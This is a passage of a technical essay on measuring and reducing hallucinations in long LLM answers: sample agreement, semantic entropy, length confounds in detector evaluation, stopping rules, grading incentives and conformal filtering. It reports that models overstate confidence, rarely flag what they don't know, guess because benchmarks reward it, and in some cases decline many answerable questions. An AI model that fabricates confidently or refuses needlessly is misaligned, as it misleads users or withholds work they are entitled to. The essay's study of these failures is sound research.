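A model should tend to repeat facts it has learned and vary the details it fabricates. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses this idea to check a text against other answers to the same prompt. In the version that Spataru and colleagues found most useful, the tester generates several new biographies and finds the sentence in each that most resembles the one being checked. A small language model rates each resemblance, and the score is 1 minus the average rating.

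Suppose that the sentence is "In 1902 she married the surveyor Hugh Pell" and the tester generates three more biographies. The ratings are illustrative.

| Closest sentence in the new biography | Similarity |
|---|---|
| "She married Hugh Pell, a surveyor, in 1902." | 0.95 |
| "In 1898 she married the surveyor Hugh Pell." | 0.93 |
| "She returned to Scotland in 1911." | 0.52 |

The average is 0.80, so the score is 0.20. The second biography contradicts the year but hardly affects the score, because its wording is almost the same. The third affects the score most, although it doesn't contradict anything and only leaves out the marriage.

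Asking about each detail separately avoids both problems. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) notes that most uncertainty measures were tested on short answers and don't apply directly to single claims in long ones. One of its solutions generates five questions about each claim and averages the results. A simpler version asks one question about each claim ten times, each time in a new conversation.

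The tester can then calculate *semantic entropy*, a measure that Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024. It groups answers by meaning, so that "Pell" and "a surveyor called Hugh Pell" count as one answer. If p is the share of answers in each group, then:

semantic entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Some versions, including the one in *HEDGE* (2025), weight answers by their probability instead of just counting them.

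| Question | Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Claim in the biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom did Agnes Tarrow marry? | Hugh Pell ×10 | 0 | Hugh Pell (true) |
| In what year did she marry? | 1902 ×4, 1898 ×3, 1905 ×2, 1899 ×1 | 1.85 | 1902 (false) |
| How many daughters did she have? | Three ×10 | 0 | Three (false) |

The check gives good reason to doubt the year, but it misses the mistake about the daughters.

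### The comparison over 4,516 sentences

Spataru and colleagues compared several of these signs with factual accuracy in 4,516 sentences from biographies written by Llama 2 70B. The token-level measures were average entropy, the variance of entropy and the negative log-likelihood, which is higher for less probable sentences. All had little correlation with accuracy, and averaging them over five samples of each sentence didn't help.

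Sample agreement tracked accuracy much better. With three extra biographies per person, the score described above had a correlation of −0.41 with accuracy, negative because a higher score means less agreement. Agreement therefore accounts for about 17% of the variation in accuracy between sentences (0.41 squared). That makes it useful for choosing which sentences to check first, but it is far too weak to show which are true.

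Some of that 17% may not come from recognising false claims. Spataru and colleagues found that agreement on the opening sentence was lowest for the least popular people, about whom models also make more mistakes. A sign that only distinguished obscure people from famous ones would therefore correlate with accuracy, as would one that only distinguished early sentences from late ones. The calculation pooled all the sentences, so it doesn't measure how well agreement separates true from false claims within one biography.

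### What models say they don't know

A model can also state its own uncertainty, for instance by writing "I am not sure when she married." *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how often ten models from 2023 and 2024 do this. Its benchmark has about 4,000 long-answer questions on people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. Each question lists the details to cover, such as a film's director, release date and running time, so the models can't choose different topics.

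The researchers first asked a short question about each detail five times. If a model never gave the right answer, they counted the detail as unknown to it. They then requested the long answer and told the model to express uncertainty about anything it was unsure of. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Unknown details marked as uncertain | Uncertain statements that concerned unknown details | Known details stated correctly |
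|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6.0% | 13.8% | 87.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.0% | 8.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.8% | 40.0% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 4.0% | 57.8% | 79.9% |

GPT-4 had the highest rate of the ten models in the first column, yet it gave no warning about 94% of the details counted as unknown. A confident tone in these models is therefore almost no evidence that a claim is true. The second column probably makes the warnings look worse than they are, because a detail counted as known if at least one of five answers was correct, and a warning is reasonable when the other four are wrong.

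Training can make models express more uncertainty, but not always about the right details. After Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on long answers that expressed uncertainty, it marked 40.7% of unknown details as uncertain, up from 1.1%. But the share of known details it stated correctly fell from 81.6% to 57.6%. Overall, the share of details it handled properly hardly changed, from 50.7% to 51.1%.

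Stated percentages can be just as unreliable. *HalluCXR*, the study of chest X-rays, asked six models for their confidence from 0 to 100%. Qwen2-VL gave 100% confidence in 89% of its answers, and 73.6% of those answers contained a hallucination. Gemini 3 Flash was much better calibrated, with an average gap of about 11 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy, compared with about 73 for Qwen2-VL.

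### How a detector can seem to work by measuring length

Researchers usually evaluate detectors by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

*The Illusion of Progress* compared several detectors with simple measures of length. It used 3,610 questions from Google searches (NQ-Open), 3,842 trivia questions (TriviaQA) and 4,150 questions from SQuAD, which the models had to answer without the accompanying passages. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered each question ten times at a temperature of 1, and once more at 0.1 for scoring. GPT-4o mini judged whether that last answer was right. These are the average scores when the prompt included five sample questions and answers:

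| Warning sign | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Eigenscore (variation in internal activity) | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length over several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length between answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

For Mistral, average answer length worked better than perplexity or Eigenscore. For Llama, variation in answer length beat Eigenscore and came close to semantic entropy. Semantic entropy had the higher average for both models, so the paper's claim that length rivals or exceeds it is too strong. When the prompt had no examples, semantic entropy's lead grew. It scored 0.760 for Llama and 0.712 for Mistral, while the best length measures scored 0.680 and 0.645.

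These results also don't measure the effect of requesting a longer answer. Every prompt asked for an answer "as briefly as possible", so the model had disregarded the instruction whenever it gave a long one. The scoring also counted refusals as hallucinations, and a refusal such as "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than an answer such as "Paris". When the prompt included examples, refusals made up more than a quarter of the Llama answers scored as hallucinations on NQ-Open and SQuAD. Length may have flagged many of these refusals, which contained no false claims.

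The marking method can make the problem much worse. Many studies use ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap in wording between an answer and a short reference answer, and count any answer scoring below 0.3 as wrong. In the paper's example, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". The answer "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" scores 0.15 and fails because only one of its 12 words matches. With a one-word reference, any answer of six words or more fails, even if it is correct.

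If the marking method treats long answers as wrong, any detector that responds to length will appear to work. For Mistral without examples, length alone scored 0.908 with ROUGE-L marking and 0.644 with GPT-4o mini marking. Eigenscore, which correlated with length at 0.89 in Mistral's answers, fell from 0.817 to 0.656 with the same change of marker. In another test, repeating the text of each answer four times raised the AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964, although the repetition added no information.

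*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) argues that a bias shared by the detector and the marking shifts AUROC in one direction instead of just adding noise. A larger test wouldn't correct that shift. According to the paper, length is the most severe case, but vocabulary and writing style could have the same effect when a language model does the marking.

Not every detector simply tracks answer length. In one dataset in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the share of one model's answers that contained hallucinations rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. The uncertainty measures still showed no recurring dependence on length. Length dependence therefore has to be tested separately for each detector, model and task.

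### Why length worked on some X-ray questions

*HalluCXR* used length itself as the warning sign. Six models examined 856 chest X-rays and answered three kinds of question about each, which produced 15,408 answers. The area under the curve (AUC, another name for AUROC) was 0.782 for all the answers together, but it varied widely with the question:

| Question | AUC for length |
|---|---|
| All three kinds together | 0.782 |
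| Suggest possible diagnoses | 0.789 |
| Describe all the findings | 0.645 |
| Is one named finding present? | 0.449 |

On the questions about a named finding, length predicted hallucinations slightly worse than chance. These answers averaged 299 characters, while those suggesting diagnoses averaged 1,876 and nearly always contained a hallucination. Much of the overall score could therefore come from distinguishing the two kinds of question. Suppose 20 of 100 short answers and 90 of 100 long ones are wrong, and length doesn't predict errors within either group. The AUC for all 200 answers would still be 0.85.

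The 0.789 for diagnoses has a similar weakness. BiomedCLIP, which picks findings from a fixed list instead of writing text, averaged 128 characters, and 79.1% of its answers contained hallucinations. The other five models averaged 1,399 to 2,752 characters, and at least 96.5% of their answers contained hallucinations. Based on these figures, about two-thirds of the answers without hallucinations came from BiomedCLIP. A rule that checked only whether an answer came from BiomedCLIP would score about 0.77, so length may be little help in identifying which of a given model's diagnoses are wrong.

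The paper suggests flagging answers longer than 745 characters. That cutoff would miss most of BiomedCLIP's hallucinations and would flag a typical GPT-5.1 description, which had 2,084 characters, whether it was right or wrong. Reading X-rays is also a different task from recalling facts, and the scoring counted missed findings as hallucinations, so even a very short answer could contain one.

### A validation procedure

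Before using a warning sign on long answers, a tester should compare it with length alone, then try to rule out other ways it could succeed without tracking truth.

1. Have people check a random sample of claims against a reliable source, without seeing the warning scores or the requested lengths. This catches errors in automated marking, including a preference for short answers. Keep refusals in a separate category.
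2. Compare true and false claims from answers of similar length, and from similar positions within them. This catches signs that only measure length or lateness. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did the first part by sorting outputs into four groups by length. Its detector scored between 0.955 and 0.980 in every group, so length can't explain its success there. However, the longest tenth of the outputs started at only 292 characters and contained just 31 examples, on which the detector scored 0.865 with a wide margin of error. Those results can't show how it would perform on 500-word biographies.
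3. Report results separately for famous and obscure subjects. This catches signs that only recognise obscurity. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, divided Wikipedia pages into ten groups by how central they are in the network of links, and took 500 from each. A similar grouping would work for biographies.
4. Include closed lists with known answers, such as the colours of the Olympic rings. The tester can mark every item with certainty, which catches signs that seem to fail only because a source lacks a true fact. List items are also similar in length. But these facts are usually well known, so success on them may not carry over to obscure biographies.
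5. Include invented subjects, for which every specific claim is false. This catches signs that treat a consistent or confident fabrication as true. Real but obscure subjects are a necessary control, since a detector that flags everything would otherwise get a perfect score.
6. Shuffle the true and false labels within each biography many times, leaving the warning scores in place, and recalculate AUROC. If it was 0.75 before shuffling and averages 0.70 afterwards, most of the apparent success came from differences between biographies. For token-level measures, also put the sentences in a different order, replace pronouns with names and score the text again. If the high scores stay at the end instead of moving with the claims, the sign is tracking position.
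7. Choose the sign and its threshold using some models, then test them on others. This catches rules that suit only one model's habits. In *The Illusion of Progress*, perplexity had a correlation of 0.84 with length for Llama but −0.42 for Mistral, so a correction for length based on one would have made the other worse. Other languages need a separate test too. *MUCH* (2025) provides claims in English, French, Spanish and German together with the data needed to calculate token probabilities.

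Bang and colleagues invented 8,000 names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines by mixing words from real names and checking that the combinations weren't in their databases. For another 1,950 businesses, events and products, two language models proposed names and a third combined them. A web search then confirmed that nothing by those names existed. The first method is less certain to produce an invented subject, because a species missing from one database could still be real.

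GPT-4o treated 65.9% of the mixed names as real, but only 18.7% of the names from language models. The mixed names may be more convincing because they contain real scientific words. A detector tested on only one type of name could therefore look much better or worse than it would on the other.

Their results also show why real subjects are needed as a control. Llama 3.1 405B accepted 6.9% of all invented subjects, while GPT-4o accepted 42.3%. But Llama also declined 56.8% of the questions that Wikipedia could answer, compared with 4.1% for GPT-4o. Llama's low rate of fabrication seems largely due to its general tendency to decline questions.

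### When every sample repeats the same mistake

Even a sign that passes all these tests can miss an error that the model makes consistently. In the example above, the claim that Tarrow had three daughters appears in every sample, although the dictionary gives two. Sample agreement measures how stable an answer is, and a model can repeat a false claim it has learned as consistently as a true one.

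The mistake may come from the training text. Bang and colleagues define hallucination as a departure from the training data or the prompt. By that definition, a model that repeats a mistake from an old obituary in its training data hasn't hallucinated, even though its answer is wrong.

A misleading association can have the same effect, as when Gemma 2 9B usually attributed the Volvo B58 bus to BMW. More samples give a more precise estimate of how often the model makes this mistake, but no new evidence about who built the bus.

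Rewording the question is a better test of stability. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) divides confident wrong answers into those where the model answers correctly under some other wording, instruction or sampling setting, and those where it never does. Testing more variations can move an answer from the second group to the first, but never back. But sorting answers this way requires knowing the correct answer. A user who doesn't know it can see only that the answer changed, not which version is right.

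Sample agreement can also cast doubt on true claims. In the earlier example of ten answers about Tarrow, 30 of the 80 correct facts appeared only once. A rule that kept only facts found in at least two answers would discard all 30, including many of the less familiar details that someone might want from a longer biography. Asking about each of those facts directly is fairer, because it distinguishes facts the other answers left out from facts they contradict.

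Contradictions between answers are stronger evidence of error than agreement is of accuracy. If ten answers give four different years for Tarrow's wedding, at least three of them must be wrong, but ten answers that give the same year could also all be wrong.

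## Choosing a length and a stopping point

A user who can't identify the false claims in a biography can still limit their number by requesting a shorter one. The right length depends on how much harm a false claim does compared with the benefit of a true one.

### A stopping rule

Suppose that a true fact is worth 1 point and a false one costs c points. A fact with probability p of being true then adds p − c(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero when:

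p > c / (1 + c)

If a true fact earns 1 point and a false one loses c points, a user should keep adding facts while marginal precision is above c / (1 + c). This threshold is 80% when c is 4 and 90% when c is 9.

For GPT-4o's biographies, marginal precision was about 94.5% in the first 100 words, 89.9% in the next 100 and 89.4% in the 300 after that. The table shows the resulting scores, assuming 20 facts per 100 words.

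| Words requested | True facts | False facts | Score if c = 4 | Score if c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.9 | 1.1 | 14.5 | **9.0** |
| 200 | 36.9 | 3.1 | 24.4 | 8.8 |
| 500 | 90.5 | 9.5 | **52.5** | 5.0 |

With c = 9, the user should stop near 100 words. Continuing to 200 words barely changes the score, because 89.9% is almost at the threshold, but by 500 words the score has fallen by nearly half. With c = 4, the score is still rising at 500 words, so the user should ask for more.

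Using average precision to choose a stopping point leads to the wrong choice here. The 500-word biographies are 90.5% correct overall, which is above the 90% threshold, but with c = 9 everything after the first 100 words lowers the score.

The value of c depends on what the text is for. Someone looking for leads to follow up in an archive might set it below 1, because a false lead wastes little time. Someone writing an obituary for print might set it at 20, which gives a threshold of 95%. Even GPT-4o's first 100 words fall just short of that, so the writer shouldn't use any of the text unchecked.

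The rule as stated treats all true facts as equally valuable. *Only Say What You Know* derives a general version where a true fact earns u₁ points, an error loses u₂, and the threshold is u₂ / (u₁ + u₂). If later facts are minor and earn only a quarter of a point each, but an error still loses 4 points, the threshold rises from 80% to 94%, and the user should stop at 100 words. If errors about minor matters also lose only a quarter as many points, the threshold stays at 80%.

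Marginal precision also varies between subjects. In the Agnes Tarrow illustration, 70% of the facts that the longer biography added were correct, so the longer version is worth having only if the penalty for a false fact is less than about 2.3 points.

### Stopping before the errors

Spataru and colleagues tried several ways of ending Llama 2 70B's biographies early. The last two columns below come from multiplying the average number of facts by precision.

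| Method | Facts | Precision | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write to the token limit | 43.9 | 44.6% | 19.6 | 24.3 |
| Ideal stop | 10.0 | 81.7% | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| Stop when an ending is among the five likeliest tokens | 14.5 | 58.0% | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Stop when samples disagree | 13.4 | 67.6% | 9.1 | 4.3 |
| Reranking, no early stop | 40.2 | 53.3% | 21.4 | 18.8 |
| Reranking, and stop when samples disagree | 17.1 | 67.2% | 11.5 | 5.6 |

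The ideal stopping point is the one that best separates correct facts from incorrect ones. Finding it requires knowing which facts are true, so it shows only what a perfect detector of that point could achieve. Stopping there removes 92% of the incorrect facts but also 58% of the correct ones. About a third of the discarded facts are correct, so by the stopping rule, discarding them raises the score if the penalty for a false fact is more than about half a point.

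The researchers ended the text when a sentence's SelfCheckGPT score, which measures disagreement between samples, was more than 50% above that of the opening sentence. For reranking, they generated five versions of each sentence, discarded any that had already appeared, and kept the one that agreed best with the other samples.

Adding reranking to the early stop gave about two more correct facts per biography at almost the same precision. Spataru and colleagues report that the combination kept 53.7% of the correct facts, but going by their figures, this is a share of the correct facts in the full-length reranked biography. The combination produced about 59% as many correct facts as the original biography.

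These gains need much more computation. By the paper's estimates, stopping on disagreement took about eight times as much computation as writing the ordinary biography, and the version with reranking took about 19 times as much. Stopping when an ending becomes likely took about half as much as the ordinary biography, because it only shortens the text.

With c = 1, the ordinary biography scores −4.8, stopping on disagreement scores 4.7, and adding reranking raises this to 5.9. With c = 4, only the ideal stop does better than writing nothing, because every other method leaves precision below 80%. Early stopping therefore improves a poor source, but can't make it suitable for uses where errors do serious harm.

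Llama 2 70B had no instruction training and usually kept writing until it reached the limit. Chat models end their own answers, so early stopping may help them less. Spataru and colleagues also expect their stopping thresholds to need adjusting for other models. Outside biographies, their results were mixed. On 5,000 Wikipedia topics, stopping at a likely ending raised one of four measures of agreement with the real article from 30.9 to 36.6, but lowered another from 19.5 to 12.7. Reranking without an early stop improved all four.

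### Asking the model to stop by itself

Telling a model to list only facts it is sure of and then stop is simpler, but it led nearly all the instruction-trained models that Ivgi and colleagues tested to fabricate more. The researchers suggest that the models were "sure" of their false answers. The instruction also began by telling the models to complete the list, which may have made their lists longer.

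Models without instruction training got three worked examples instead, each a short list followed by a change of topic. This helped the Llama models, which often changed the subject rather than continuing the list. Pythia and OLMo improved only slightly and still averaged more than seven false answers.

Nobody seems to have repeated this list test on newer models. The closest tests measure whether a model will decline single questions when the prompt penalizes errors. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 frontier models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, stated a penalty of 1 to 100 points for a wrong answer, and allowed them to decline. At a penalty of 100 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models almost never declined at any penalty, and as the penalty rose, their average scores soon fell below zero, the score they would have received for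 declining every question.

More explicit instructions have not reliably fixed this. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) added a sentence telling models to use their stated confidence to decide whether to answer, but their behaviour hardly changed. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) prompted Gemma 3 27B to decline whenever its confidence was below a given threshold. The model declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and only 34.4% above that.

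Some models decline too many questions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports that GPT-4o declined 47% of questions in one test, although the threshold was only 10%. It also cites a study in which an explicit "I don't know" instruction drastically reduced the number of questions that Llama 3 8B answered. A request to "leave out anything you aren't sure of" could therefore have too little effect or far too much, depending on the model and the wording.

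The same review of earlier work suggests separating the two tasks. In one study, models made better decisions when they answered, estimated their confidence and calculated the expected score as separate steps. In another, applying a threshold to the model's stated confidence afterwards improved the result. For a biography, a user could ask for a list of facts with a confidence figure for each, then delete those below c / (1 + c). Stated confidence is often far too high, so the user should first check a sample to see how often claims marked "90%" are true.

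### Why grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep guessing because most tests reward it. A typical test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer.

A model that always guesses gets a higher test score than one that has the same knowledge but admits uncertainty, so developers who try to raise such scores end up favouring guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit, but its scoring scale might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that included a fabrication.

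Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This formula inverts the stopping rule, since a target of c / (1 + c) gives a penalty of c. A target of 90% gives a penalty of 9. For a target of 75%, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.

The same incentive applies to long answers. If a test counts only the correct facts in a biography, a model loses nothing by adding an invented award. Kalai and colleagues, who discuss biographies only briefly, count one with any false claims as an error, though they say it would be natural to consider how many errors there are. Strict all-or-nothing grading would create the opposite problem. Each added claim would earn nothing if true and could ruin the score if false, so a model would do best to write a single safe sentence.

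The argument about incentives is sound, but it shows only what a model that maximised its test score would do. Kalai and colleagues did not test whether changing the grading in training reduces fabrication. Other evidence suggests that reducing it this way could be difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier method that trained a model with varying confidence targets and matching penalties. The model hallucinated at largely the same rate whichever target the prompt stated. Better grading would remove a reason to guess, but a model also has to learn which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

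### Training a model to leave out weak claims

*Only Say What You Know* describes *calibration-aware generation*, which trains a reasoning model to label its own reasoning as reliable or unreliable and then base its answer on the reliable parts. The researchers built the training data as follows:

1. The model answers a question, and the researchers save both its reasoning and its answer.
2. An evaluator splits each step of the reasoning into claims and checks them with web search.
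3. If the share of supported claims in a step reaches a set threshold, the step gets the label "reliable". Otherwise it gets "unreliable", or "nonverifiable" if it makes no claim that can be checked.
4. GPT-5 rewrites the answer, leaving out or softening anything that depends on unreliable steps and adding nothing new.

The model then trains on about 5,000 such examples, after which it writes the labels itself, without search. For smaller models, the researchers added a second stage in which a larger trained model guided the smaller model's own answers token by token.

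In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting in step 4 raised average precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. GPT-5 judged that 96% of the rewritten answers added nothing to the original reasoning and answer, but GPT-5 had also done the rewriting.

The table below gives the results for biographies after the first stage of training. Each cell shows precision followed by recall, which counts supported claims up to a fixed number K. The last column shows an alternative that rewards factual answers during training.

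| Model | Before | Calibration-aware training | Factuality reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 30.7% / 65.2% | 45.6% / 57.9% | 29.7% / 65.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 35.8% / 64.4% | 48.4% / 67.1% | 36.5% / 74.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.4% / 60.7% | 52.2% / 77.0% | 44.2% / 76.0% |

Calibration-aware training raised precision by 11 to 15 points, but more than half of the claims from two of the three models were still unsupported. Under the stopping rule, even the best of the three, Llama with 52.2% precision, has a positive score only if the penalty for a false fact is less than about 1.1 points.

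The paper doesn't report the raw number of facts, so it is hard to judge how many true ones the shorter answers left out. Qwen3 14B's visible answers became 61% shorter, while its reasoning shrank by only 3%. If its claims fell in proportion to answer length, the average number of true facts across the five benchmarks would have fallen by about 55%, but average recall fell only from 79.9% to 78.8%. Either the model removed mostly filler and false claims, or it also removed many true facts beyond K, which this recall measure doesn't count.

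In one experiment, changing "unreliable" labels to "reliable" made answers longer, and the reverse change made them shorter, which supports the claim that the labels control what the model includes. A label threshold of 40% to 50% gave the best combined scores. Under the stopping rule, that is roughly equivalent to a penalty of two-thirds of a point to one point for each false fact. The researchers tested thresholds only up to 60%, so someone who needs 90% precision would want a stricter version than they trained.

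Training models to refuse whole questions worked much worse. It lowered Qwen3 14B's average combined score from 67.5 to 44.2, because a model that refuses to write about Tarrow also leaves out the facts it would have gotten right.

### Rewards that guard against empty answers

A reward for precision alone would teach a model to give one safe fact and stop. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) therefore adds terms for detail and quality. If an answer has T claims, of which F are supported, its reward is:

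F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

The setting λ controls how much detail counts, and μ controls how much quality counts. Tarrow's short biography, with 18 of 20 claims supported, gets 0.86 from the first term, and her long one, with 57 of 76, gets 0.74. The long biography gets a higher total if λ is above about 0.10, assuming the quality term is the same for both. A small change in λ can therefore determine whether the model learns to write short or long answers. The logarithm makes each additional true fact worth less than the last, unlike the simple stopping rule.

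In the comparison above, this kind of reward mostly raised recall. Llama 3.1 8B gained 15 points of recall but only three of precision on biographies, and Qwen3 8B lost a point of precision. The developers of the rival method ran these tests, and the developers of this reward might have got better results with different settings. Again, the paper doesn't report the raw number of facts.

The reward in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* combines a checklist of facts with a score for general quality and a penalty for excessive length. For short questions, *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, so a model gains by refusing only when it is less than 10% sure of its answer.

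### Removing weak claims with a guarantee

*Conformal filtering* removes claims from an answer after the model has written it, using a confidence cutoff chosen to meet a target such as "80% of answers should contain no false claims". *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) summarises the basic method. A tester collects example answers, splits them into claims and gives each claim a confidence score, for instance by counting how many other samples agree with it. People then check the claims. For each answer, the tester finds the lowest cutoff that removes every false claim, then chooses one cutoff for new answers that would have been high enough for most of the examples.

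Suppose a tester has nine example biographies and a target of 80%. The tester sorts the biographies' cutoffs from lowest to highest and uses the eighth. A new biography's cutoff, if added to the list, is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth, so it has at least an 80% chance of being no higher than the cutoff the tester used.

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) reports that removing low-confidence claims raised the share of GPT-4's biographies with no false claims from about 25% to about 80%, while keeping around half of the claims. This measure is stricter than factual precision because a biography fails if it contains even one false claim.

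The guarantee holds only on average, for new subjects similar to the examples. A cutoff based on biographies of famous people might fail badly for little-known botanists. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) addresses part of this problem by adjusting the cutoff to each prompt.

An answer also counts as having no false claims if filtering removes all its claims. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) reports a test of GPT-6 Luna with access to retrieved documents. With a target of 95%, only 17.2% of answers had any claims left. Of these, 89.1% were fully supported, up from 65.3% before filtering. Counting the empty answers as successes gives a rate of 98%, although most users would have received nothing. The test didn't measure recall from memory, but the same problem could affect filtered biographies.

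### Asking for a lot, then checking and cutting

The other way of working is to request a long answer, check every claim against a source and delete the ones that fail. If a checker rejects a share a of true facts, accepts a share b of false ones, and checking one claim costs k points, then each added claim is worth on average:

p(1 − a) − c(1 − p)b − k

A checker that rejects 5% of true facts and accepts 20% of false ones would raise the highest acceptable penalty for a false fact in the added part of Tarrow's long biography from 2.3 points to about 11, ignoring the effort of checking. With a penalty of c = 9, the same checker would turn the extra 400 words in GPT-4o's biographies from a loss into a gain.

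If the user checks so carefully that a and b are close to zero, the formula reduces to p > k. Almost no false claims remain to do harm, so the user should continue as long as finding another true fact justifies the work of checking. Suppose checking a claim takes three minutes and a new fact is worth half an hour of the user's time, so k is 0.1. In the earlier example of a 1,000-word biography, four of the 17 new claims in the fourth block were correct, a proportion of 0.24, which is well above k. In the fifth block, only one of 15 was correct, or 0.07, so the user should stop there.

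Checking the long biography's 76 claims automatically would cost about 12 cents and take about 12 minutes at the rates Zhao and colleagues measured for BAFE. Having people check 500 words would cost about $15 at the rate Min and colleagues paid.

More elaborate systems need far more computation. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' FactCorrector compares every claim with every passage it retrieves. If it retrieved three new passages for each of 76 claims, one round would take more than 17,000 model calls. The same researchers also trained a small model that makes its corrections in a single call, but on everyday questions it improved precision less for all four models they tested.

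On those questions, FactCorrector raised precision from 78% to 97% with Llama 3.3 70B and from 62% to 84% with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. These figures may be too favourable, because the same assessor guided the corrections and scored the results. On history questions, where the original answers were usually more than 89% correct, FactCorrector made almost no difference. GPT-4o's biographies are about as accurate as those original history answers.

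Letting a model rewrite the answer also puts true facts at risk. In a human evaluation of 30 answers, FactCorrector fixed 67.4% of the incorrect claims but preserved only 60.9% of the correct ones. Deleting only the failed claims by hand avoids this loss. Asking a model to correct an answer from memory does not replace checking it. When gpt-oss-120b tried to correct ChatGPT's biographies from memory, their precision fell.

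Asking for a long answer and then checking it works best when the user wants many details, can find reliable sources and would lose more from a false claim than from the time spent checking. Asking for a short answer is better when the user needs only the main facts, or can't or won't check the rest. It may also be better for obscure subjects if a checker relies on general web search, because the checker could reject the details that the longer answer was meant to provide. If one source already contains nearly everything, as Tarrow's dictionary entry does, reading it is quicker than checking 76 claims against it.
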